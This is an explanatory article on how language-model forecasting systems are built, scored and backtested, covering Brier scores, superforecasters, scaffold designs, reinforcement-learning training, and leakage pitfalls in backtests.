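# Automated forecasting with language models, and how to tell who forecasts AI well

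## Forecasting questions, scores and superforecasters

Automated forecasting means using computer programs to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a government will fall before December or how much Brent crude will cost in the spring. Computers have long forecast the weather and other narrow subjects from specialised data. The newer systems run on large language models, read the news much as a human forecaster would, and answer questions in almost any field. In September 2026 one of them won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. No AI had won it before, according to the Hindustan Times.

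The methods for judging these systems grew out of earlier forecasting contests among people, particularly the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about where it was heading (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He started collecting checkable predictions from experts and waited to see which came true. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that he eventually collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, who had trouble beating even simple statistical models.

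### What makes a question forecastable

People can score a forecast only if they can later agree on what happened. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context. A pundit whose predicted event doesn't happen can always say that it nearly did or that it still will. A forecasting question prevents this by naming a precise event and a date, and by including resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for settling the question. Settling the question is called resolution.

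Writing such questions is harder than it looks. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell authors to define every term, name a source that will still exist when the question resolves, and add a fallback in case it doesn't. They also recommend Tetlock's test, which is whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria came true. "Will the United States decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as decline. The guidelines also give "Will an AI exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply?" as a question that fails. A question that passes is whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

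A bet from 2016 shows how unclear wording can make a question hard to resolve. Two people wagered on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes how, as the date approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to step in. Professionals also write flawed questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has historically had to annul about 8% of its questions. The paper estimates a rate of about 4% for questions written by its own automated system, though from a sample of only 100.

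### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores are averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, so 0.25 is the baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

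Why square the difference? Because then the best strategy is to report what you believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she expects to score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21. If she reports 90% to look decisive, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than a shrug. At 100% it is 0.30. In general, when the true chance is p and the report is f, the expected score is

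(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is zero only when the reported probability equals the true probability. The second term is the event's own uncertainty, which skill cannot remove.

Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Simpler rules can lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes one that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, so higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

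Metaculus uses another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 log points if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. Under the Brier score, being wrong at 99.9% is barely worse than being wrong at 99%. A ranking can therefore depend a little on the rule, especially if one contestant often gives probabilities near 0% or 100%.

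Some of the older papers, including the main ones on superforecasters, add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score. Their scale runs from 0 to 2, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. All Brier scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Calibration and discrimination

A good score has two sources. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration is valuable, but it is easy to achieve on its own. Suppose 60 of 200 questions resolve yes, or 30%, which is roughly the share on Metaculus. A forecaster who answers 30% on every question is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but gives no information about which events are more likely than others.

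Now suppose a colleague says 90% on 50 of the questions and 10% on the other 150, and 45 of the first group and 15 of the second happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.09. The difference comes from her ability to separate what will happen from what won't. Statisticians often call this ability "resolution", but that word also refers to the settling of questions, so "discrimination" is clearer.

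A forecaster can also discriminate well without being well calibrated. Someone who says 60% for every event that happens and 40% for every event that doesn't has separated the two perfectly, but the probabilities are much too close to 50%, and the score is 0.16. Anyone who notices the pattern can fix this by moving the probabilities towards 0% and 100%, but no such adjustment would help a forecaster who always says 30%.

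### Comparing forecasters

Comparing raw Brier scores can mislead when forecasters answer different questions, because the term p(1 − p) varies with the question. A perfect forecaster of coin flips always scores 0.25. A careless forecaster who says 10% for events whose true chance is 5% has an expected score of 0.05. A ranking by raw Brier score would put the careless forecaster far ahead, even though these scores don't show that he is better.

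The standard remedy is relative scoring, which compares each forecast only with other forecasts on the same question. If the field averages 0.30 on a hard question, where lower is better, and a forecaster scores 0.20, she is 0.10 better than the field, and that margin can be compared with her margin on an easy question. Metaculus's Peer score applies this method by taking the forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, then multiplying the result by 100, so the scores on each question sum to zero. However, the margin also depends on how skilled the other forecasters are, so beating novices by a wide margin may take less skill than narrowly beating experts.

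Comparing two groups of forecasters is harder when they have never answered the same questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an ongoing benchmark that compares language models with people. Harford notes that its human superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and the AI systems are now answering another, so the organisers have to adjust for each question's estimated difficulty.

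Forecasting an election the night before is easier than forecasting it months earlier, so Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole time a question is open.

Luck also affects forecasting scores, because the right answer to a question is a probability but the outcome is only yes or no. This is why Bosse and colleagues describe forecasting as a skill that needs especially many samples. If the true chance is always 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier score only 0.01 better per question than one who says 60%. On any single question, the first forecaster's score is 0.07 better if the event happens and 0.13 worse if it doesn't. It takes more than 300 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error.

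### The Good Judgment Project

A large tournament tested whether some people were reliably better at forecasting or whether the winners of past contests had been lucky. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five academic teams compete to forecast the kinds of political and economic events that its analysts worry about. The tournament involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016, *Superforecasting*). Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

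*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Volunteers forecast on 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average, and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. They saw their own Brier scores and a leaderboard, so they got feedback within months, whereas the experts in Tetlock's earlier research had waited years. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive either about 45 minutes of probability training or none. They compared scores within each question because volunteers chose which questions to answer.

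After the first year, the team put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five elite teams. They were the first superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues found no sign that they slid back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if their success had been luck. The superforecasters beat every other condition by a wide margin, on calibration and even more clearly on discrimination. Over the longer run, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review by the research group AI Impacts, gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year and 30% lost it, so chance and changing effort played some part.

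The design doesn't separate the superforecasters' skill from the other advantages they had from the second year. They had talented teammates, a flattering title and a great deal of enthusiasm, making 7.8 forecasts per question when other people made about 1.5. A commenter in the online discussion *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?*, who writes as a participant, argues that much of their edge came from checking the news and updating while other people's forecasts went stale. That must explain part of the edge, but it can't explain all of it, because the superforecasters were already ahead in the first week of a question, before any forecasts had gone stale. Their first-week forecasts scored about 0.13, against 0.19 to 0.23 for the other groups that year. Tetlock and colleagues left open whether the superforecasters would have done as well alone and without the title.

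Selecting good forecasters explains only part of the project's success. Its best combined forecast was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts, and it beat the unweighted average of untrained people working alone by 60% and the rival teams by 40%. Tetlock and colleagues credit recruitment, training and collaboration with improvements of roughly 10% each, and the statistical method for combining forecasts with a further 35% over an unweighted average.

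In the experiment, people who worked in teams forecast more accurately than those who only saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and both groups did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts. This went against a plausible theory that forecasters should work separately, because independent errors should cancel in the average, whereas people who talk may copy one another.

The combining method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then averaged the forecasts as odds and usually pushed the result towards 0 or 1 (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). This last step, called extremizing, is based on the idea that each person has only part of the evidence. If ten people with different information all say 70%, their combined evidence may justify a higher probability. Squaring the odds of 7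 to 3, for example, would give about 84%. Extremizing is contested. One expert interviewed by AI Impacts thought its success in the tournament was a fluke, and it added little when the forecasters were already superforecasters.

Even the project's best forecasters could be surprised. In September 2011 they gave about a 20% chance to a lethal clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. That was the base rate, meaning how often such events had happened in past periods of the same length. They lowered their estimate as weeks passed without a clash. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored about 0.66. The teams' method may still have been sound, but one question isn't enough to tell.

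### The steps of forecasting work

The probability is the visible product, but several kinds of work go into it:

1. Somebody chooses what is worth asking and writes a question that will resolve cleanly.
2. Forecasters research it: the current state of affairs, the base rate, any scheduled decisions, what informed people expect.
3. Each turns the evidence into a probability, often by starting from the base rate and adjusting for what is peculiar to the case.
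4. Somebody aggregates the separate estimates into one.
5. Forecasters update as news comes in, or as time runs out without any.
6. Somebody resolves the question against its criteria.
7. Somebody scores the forecasts, and the scores show whom to trust next time.

A program can do any one of these while people do the rest, or several programs can divide them up. Bosse and colleagues used separate AI agents to write questions, research them and resolve them. When Google released its model Gemini 3 Pro late in the project, they had it estimate probabilities from research that OpenAI's GPT-5 had already gathered. A poor score alone therefore doesn't show which part went wrong. A system may reason well from an outdated article, or research well and then give every question a probability of 50%.

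It is hard to recognise an accurate forecaster, human or machine, on questions about advanced AI. The Good Judgment Project had hundreds of questions that resolved within months, nearly all of them about politics and economics. AI Impacts warns that the project's lessons may not carry over to technological progress or to the more distant future. Most of the important questions about AI have not resolved, so forecasters cannot yet be scored on them.

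## How language-model forecasting systems work

A language model has no information about events after its training data ends, so it cannot forecast current affairs well on its own. Developers build a program around it, called a scaffold, that lets it search the news, collects several forecasts from it and combines them into one.

*Approaching human-level forecasting with language models* (2024), by Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and colleagues, set the pattern for early systems. In these systems, the model wrote a few search queries, the scaffold ran them once, and the model turned the results into a probability. The forecasting startup Mantic still separates research from prediction, and it credits this early work for the arrangement in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), a guest post for Thinking Machines. Models have since become much better at reasoning, and scaffolds now usually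 let the model choose each search based on the results of the last. Some developers have also started training models specifically to forecast.

### One question from start to finish

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried a forecasting system made by the company FutureSearch and described the result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had read 16 websites and started three subagents, which are extra copies of the model that work on parts of the problem. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. The forecast cost him $8.

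The explanation that came with the answer shows that the system split the question into several conditions, all of which had to be met. Scientists would have to defeat more than 200 viruses, the project would have to get its products through trials and approval, people would have to be willing to use nasal sprays or air cleaning for a mild illness, and someone would have to measure the drop. Each condition is easier to research than the original question, and splitting the question also makes it harder to overlook how quickly a chain of conditions becomes unlikely. If each of four steps has a 50% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, all four succeed only about 6% of the time.

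The next step is to filter the search results, because some articles are irrelevant or out of date. An old article can mislead the forecasting model if it describes an event that happened last week as still pending. Some scaffolds have a model check each result for relevance and date before the forecasting model sees it.

The model then needs a starting point, usually a base rate. For colds, the system pointed to 50 years of failed attempts at a vaccine. Metaculus gives its own simple systems a prompt that begins by telling the model it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The Center for AI Safety's *Superhuman Automated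 Forecasting* describes an earlier system, from 2024, that had the model list and weigh reasons on both sides, adjust for the news media's bias toward bad and sensational news, and then check its tentative answer. Other researchers disputed that system's claimed accuracy.

Nobody can score the 7% forecast until 2040. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster told Alexander 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording.

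### What search adds

The AI laboratory at the hedge fund Bridgewater built the best-documented system, the AIA Forecaster. Ten copies of OpenAI's model o3 research a question independently (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). Each copy decides what to look up, reads the results and can search again. A supervising model then tries to settle their disagreements, and a formula adjusts the final probability.

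The report is especially useful because its authors tested the parts separately. These are the Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench (lower is better):

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search with three queries fixed in advance | 0.1174 |
| Search that each agent directs itself, ten runs averaged | 0.1140 |
| The same, with the supervising model | 0.1125 |
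| Full system, with the final correction | 0.1076 |

All of these scores come from backtests, which use questions that have already resolved and withhold later information as far as possible. The scores may not be trustworthy, but they are probably more reliable for comparing versions of one system than for comparing a system with people.

The first ForecastBench results suggested that search didn't help and might even hurt. Alur and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the earlier searches were poor. With fixed queries and the weaker of their two search providers, the score was 0.1217 (lower is better), hardly better than with no search. The second is that the earlier systems had often seen a prediction-market price, which already reflects a lot of news. On the 76 questions that came from prediction markets, the AIA system scored 0.116 with neither search nor price, 0.103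 with only the price, 0.085 with only search and 0.075 with both. Copying the market price would have scored 0.096, better than the system did when it had the price but no search.

Search made a much larger difference on live questions. In August 2025 the team ran the system on open prediction markets, and 64 of them closed within days. The system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the model must often have been confidently wrong. This is probably because its knowledge was more than a year old by then, whereas the ForecastBench questions dated from 2024. Sixty-four questions is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

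### Combining several forecasts

A single run is unreliable because the agent may miss a key article or use the wrong base rate. Averaging the forecasts from several runs helps. Suppose three runs forecast 50%, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the three scores average 0.517 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49. In both cases, the average forecast scores 0.027 better than a run picked at random would on average. This gain always equals the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps more when the runs disagree more.

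In the AIA tests, most of the gain from averaging several runs came from the first five, and taking the median or dropping the extremes worked about as well as a plain average. But averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share, and ten copies of one model reading similar articles will share many errors. This is why some developers mix models. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source entry in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, includes xAI's Grok because its errors differ from those of the other models. Adding more forecasters stops helping when the added ones are weak. When Metaculus combined the best two to ten systems from that tournament, each combination did somewhat better against its professional forecasters than the top system alone, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Combinations of 30 or more did clearly worse.

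Having another model read all the forecasts and judge between them mostly does not beat averaging them. Alur and colleagues tried a method from the paper by Halawi and colleagues, in which a model reasons from the separate forecasts to a final one. It scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Having the model pick the best of the ten forecasts was worse still, at 0.1191.

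In the version that worked, the supervising model has a narrower job. It looks for points on which the ten agents disagree, such as the right base rate, and runs new searches to settle them. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The scaffold uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the average.

The supervisor improved the score slightly, from 0.1140 to 0.1125. The report gives two scores, 0.1182 and 0.1199, for what it describes as the same single-run baseline. Chance alone moved that baseline by 0.0017, more than the 0.0015 gained from the supervisor, though single runs are noisier than averages.

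### Correcting the final probability

The last step uses no language model. Alur and colleagues found that models hedge, giving answers too close to 50%, and they suspect this comes from the training that makes chatbots agreeable to human raters. In one example, o3 was asked whether a swimming record would survive another month. It calculated about a 0.13% chance of the record falling in any given week, then lowered its answer from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. In another, less convincing example, the model gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month. The index did rise, but the base rate was about 61%, so 60% was a sensible answer.

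The remedy is Platt scaling, which stretches probabilities away from 50%. It takes the logarithm of the odds and multiplies it by a constant *a*, so a forecast *p* becomes

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

If *a* is 1.5, a forecast of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 8 to 1, or 89%, because multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 is the same as raising the odds to the power 1.5. Similarly, 20% becomes 11%, and 50% stays at 50%. A fuller version adds a second constant, which corrects a general lean towards yes or no. The AIA Forecaster uses only the multiplier, set at √3, or about 1.73, a value taken from earlier theoretical work to avoid tuning on its own test. That turns 80% into 92%, and would turn a raw forecast of 7%, like the one about colds, into about 1%.

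This is the same operation as the extremizing that the Good Judgment Project applied to its crowd forecasts. The argument for using it on language models is that they are underconfident, and if they aren't, the correction makes their forecasts worse. For example, if the formula changes a forecast of 80% to 89%, the expected Brier score improves by 0.008 if such events happen 89% of the time, but worsens by 0.008 if they happen 80% of the time. The break-even point is about 84%. On any single question, the correction also magnifies the error if the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. A forecast of 40% becomes 35%, and if the event then happens, the score worsens from 0.36 to 0.42.

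In the AIA tests, the correction improved the plain average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than the supervisor had achieved. With constants learned instead from an older set of questions, the score improved to 0.1104, a little over half as much. It's unclear what the supervisor adds after correction, because the report gives 0.1076 for both the corrected average and the full system. Metaculus (2026), in a synthesis of 11 of its analyses, reports that the same kind of correction improved Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in the first half of 2025.

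The company Cassi skips this correction because it finds that current models are already well calibrated. Both approaches could be right, since the need for correction depends on the model. A developer can check whether a system needs it by comparing the system's recent probabilities with what happened.

Some developers also cap their forecasts, for example between 3% and 97%. This counteracts Platt scaling at the extremes, but it makes sense under the logarithmic score used in Metaculus tournaments, where one misread article can cancel the gains from many good forecasts. A cap matters less on ForecastBench, which uses the Brier score.

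### Two other designs

Cassi's system, which did well on ForecastBench in 2026, follows similar steps. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that it generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves articles, and filters them for relevance and recency. Two models (o3 and GPT-5 in the version they describe) make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to reach a final number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 Cassi had refined how the system gathers and organises information but kept the overall design.

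For questions from prediction markets, Cassi also has a model review any forecast that differs a lot from the market price, and the model may change it. This step improved the overall score by nearly 0.01, a large gain by the standards of the AIA tests. It is doubtful how much of that gain reflects forecasting ability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the ForecastBench entrants that had enough resolved market questions and found none that clearly beat the market price it had been given.

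GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for automated systems, spends most of its effort on research. According to its maker's public description, which Metaculus passes on, it runs several research processes in parallel: the news service AskNews, two research models from the search company Perplexity, a GPT-5 web search, and assistants that open the web pages named in the resolution criteria and take screenshots for a model to read. Checking those pages is sensible because many questions depend on a particular number on a particular page, which a news search may never find. The system then forecasts several times, checks that the answers follow the platform's rules, and aggregates them. The description includes no supervising model or Platt scaling. Metaculus says it isn't claiming that any part of this design caused the system's success.

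A complicated scaffold may not be necessary. xAI's entry on ForecastBench gave a preview version of Grok 4.20 the question and tools for searching the web, searching posts on X and running code, then averaged eight forecasts. In January 2026 it was level with Cassi's entry. The two companies used different models, so this doesn't show that Cassi's extra steps are useless.

### Training on resolved questions

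The systems described so far use models that weren't trained specifically to forecast. Developers can also train a model on past questions by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. They pick questions that resolved after the model's training data ended, so the answers are available for scoring but weren't in that data. The model reads the question and some news from before the outcome, reasons, and gives a probability. Its reward is the negative of its Brier score. Because the Brier score is proper, the model should get the highest reward in the long run by reporting its actual estimate.

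An ordinary training method can make a model overconfident. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tried a popular algorithm called GRPO, which has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. For each question, standard GRPO also divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. Suppose a set of events each has a true chance of 90%, and the model answers 95% on one attempt and 98% on another. The 98% answer scores better by 0.002 if the event happens, and the 95% answer scores better by 0.058 if it doesn't. Over ten such events, the one that doesn't happen should outweigh the nine that do, which would push the model down towards 90%. But dividing by the standard deviation makes every comparison count the same, so the nine pushes up outweigh the one push down and the model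 drifts towards 100%.

Turtel and colleagues saw this happen after standard GRPO, when 39% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share fell to 8%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both. They also showed the model each question only once, in date order, because it would have started to memorise outcomes on a second pass.

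Their model was small, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained it on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, then added 100,000 program-generated questions in a second round. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven runs scored 0.190, better than the untrained model's 0.215 and the 0.202 of OpenAI's much larger o1. Calibration also improved, with the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies falling from 8.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Polymarket's own prices did much better than the trained model, scoring 0.151.

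Real questions are scarce, so several groups generate training questions from news reports. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on generated questions, matched OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 15 times as many. A later version of the work, *Curating the Future* (2026), adds that training directly on the generated questions made the model worse, and that it improved only after the questions were carefully selected. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trains small models with a tool for looking up past revisions of Wikipedia pages.

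Mantic has applied the method to a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. It trained the model on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?", after Mantic's research agents had gathered material on each. The model describes several scenarios for when the event might happen, with a weight and a spread of dates for each, and the scaffold uses these to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline. On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On this scale, answering 50% to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

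Without Mantic's research and scenario tools, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never matched the untrained model with research, so good research and tools helped this model more than training did. Mantic's training questions ran until December 2025, after the test questions had opened, so the model could have learned about the test period from some of the later outcomes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by making every test forecast later than the last training outcome.

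The trained model may be more useful in a group than alone, since it makes different mistakes from the big commercial models. In the best mix of five forecasts that Thinking Machines reports, two came from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was the hardest to replace, followed by the trained model. Mantic seems to have chosen the mix using the same questions it used for scoring, so the exact proportions probably mean little.

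### The model or the scaffold

Metaculus has the most evidence on which choices matter, because it has run tournaments for automated systems, which it calls bots, since 2024. It also enters simple bots of its own. Metaculus says these do one search, run a short prompt five times and submit the combined forecast. They all use the same prompt, so differences between them come mostly from the model each one uses.

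At first the model mattered most. Until mid-2025, the simple bots with the newest models placed in the top six every quarter, ahead of many entries that had taken far more work. Scaffolds also made some difference. In the first quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that a hobbyist's bot using only GPT-4o and its smaller version came 8th, while Metaculus's own simple bot with GPT-4o came 44th, second to last.

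By fall 2025 most serious competitors were using a frontier model (34 of the 39 developers in a Metaculus survey said they were), and the scaffold then explained more of the remaining differences. The five best bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot using the same model by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's Peer score. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth around nine months of model progress, though the range of scores implies anywhere from about six to twelve. Luck probably inflates the estimate because Metaculus picked those five bots for finishing at the top, and an ordinary scaffold is worth less.

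Changing the model within a fixed scaffold also makes a large difference. Alur and colleagues ran six models in the AIA pipeline, without its supervisor, on a harder set of market questions. Scores ranged from 0.1195 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.1485 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.1412 and the older o3 scored 0.1242, so a newer model isn't always a better forecaster. Claude Sonnet 4 may have had an unfair advantage, because its training data extended past the dates of some questions.

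Metaculus's advice on the details of scaffolds rests on weaker evidence. Much of it comes from the fall 2025 survey, which covered 29 prize winners and 10 others, and the results are correlations among bots:

- Bots with more research sources scored higher (a correlation of 0.42). Winners used 1.75 sources on average and the others used one.
- Among winners, those who capped their forecasts did better (0.48), as did those who calculated base rates explicitly (0.38).
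- Winners made about 28 calls to a language model per question, and the others made 7.
- Development time had almost no correlation with score (0.08).

None of these correlations shows what would happen if a developer added a source or a cap to an existing bot. People who pay for three research services probably also buy better models, run them more often and check their results. A survey that compares many features across 39 bots will also turn up a few strong correlations by chance.

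The evidence on search providers is better, because Metaculus ran otherwise similar bots with different providers. Over three seasons, the leader kept changing and no provider had a statistically significant advantage, though AskNews looked best in early 2025. In the AIA tests, one provider consistently beat the other, but those tests compared only two providers on one set of questions. Letting the model direct its own search helped with both providers.

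Software errors also lower bots' scores. The maker of nostreambot reported that one mistake with units lost him 80 points on a single question, and that missing ten questions lost him about 150. Other developers found that their bots sometimes treated an open question as already resolved and submitted a forecast close to certainty.

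## Tests on past questions

Developers can use a backtest to check whether changing a prompt has improved the forecasts. In a backtest, the system forecasts as of some past date on questions that have since resolved, so the check can take an afternoon. Testing on live questions takes months because the events have to happen first.

Backtests also provide much larger samples. To find out how many runs were worth averaging, Alur and colleagues collected 50 forecasts on each of 1,610 questions, about 80,000 in all. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that developers can wipe a bot's memory and rerun it on the same questions with different instructions, which nobody can do with a person. A backtest that compares a system with people therefore needs questions that people answered before the events.

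Tests on past questions depend on keeping the outcome from the system. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this fails.

### What the model remembers

Suppose a test has a model forecast, as of early 2023, whether a country will enter a recession by the end of that year. A model trained on text from 2024 may recall the answer from its training data. Telling it to ignore information from after early 2023 doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which information that is.

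Developers therefore prefer questions that resolved after a model's published training cutoff, but these cutoffs are approximate. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, and in a test by Paleka and colleagues, the model answered that it knew of no meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When they changed the prompt to say that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on November 15. That date became public only on November 8, after the stated cutoff, but the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

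Only a model's release date puts a firm limit on what its training data could include. By that standard, the main AIA test can't rule out that o3 had seen some of the answers, because the questions began resolving in July 2024 and OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. But o3's published training cutoff was before July 2024, and there is no sign that it had seen them.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the value it would have without the leak to the outcome. The squared error, or Brier score, then falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). For example, if the forecast without the leak is 40% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the score by three-quarters, to 0.09.

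The usual check for this kind of leak is whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, which an auditor would have read as leakage. This is probably because a model's knowledge becomes outdated, which gives it a legitimate advantage on events soon after its training ended.

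Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. The first is to look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the model's cutoff, which suggests a leak because memorised answers stop there, while knowledge goes stale gradually. The second is to compare the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff and can't have seen the answers. Five models that looked suspicious on the simple comparison showed no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested. They conclude that backtests are still usable if researchers have a reference of this kind. Their method is for models without search tools, and search introduces other leaks.

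### Search results from after the event

Search engines can usually limit results by date, but a page dated before the cutoff may contain later information. Alur and colleagues asked a search provider whether the chess player Arjun Erigaisi would keep his rating, with a cutoff of July 21, 2024. The answer included his passing 2800 in December 2024 and finishing 10th in a tournament in 2025, because it drew on the current version of a Wikipedia page. Pages with a box that always shows today's share price cause the same problem.

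Hindsight can also affect how a search engine ranks pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, one of the top results was an article about how the Electoral College works. That article could well have been written before 2020, but nobody would have connected it with the date until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. A filter that looks for facts from after the cutoff would not catch pages like these.

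Leaks can greatly distort test results. In one AIA test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076 on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets and seemed to have beaten the market prices, which scored 0.1106 (lower is better). Alur and colleagues then found that 17% of the model's searches had returned information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions, and they called the result a mirage. None of the other models they tried had exploited the leaks as effectively, so a leakage rate measured with one model may not hold for another.

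Filtering out contaminated articles helps, but it can introduce another bias. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original version of an updated article may have suggested the wrong answer. A forecaster at the time would have read it and perhaps been misled, but the filter removes it from the backtested system's sources.

### Questions chosen with hindsight

In 2021, a forecaster could reasonably ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A developer might include that question in a 2025 backtest, because her death in 2022 resolved it. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so by 2025 the question could only have resolved "no". A system that can tell that the year is 2025 and that the questions have all resolved can work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

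Real test sets contain questions like this. In their 2024 paper, Halawi and colleagues used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that early only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set was trivial for the same reason. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been settled by the time of the test.

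The AIA team's market questions have a milder version of the problem. They come from markets that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025, including some that closed before their deadlines because the event had already happened. The team hid the true closing dates so the model couldn't use them as a clue. But the set leaves out markets with the same deadlines where the event hadn't happened yet, so it probably has too many events that came true.

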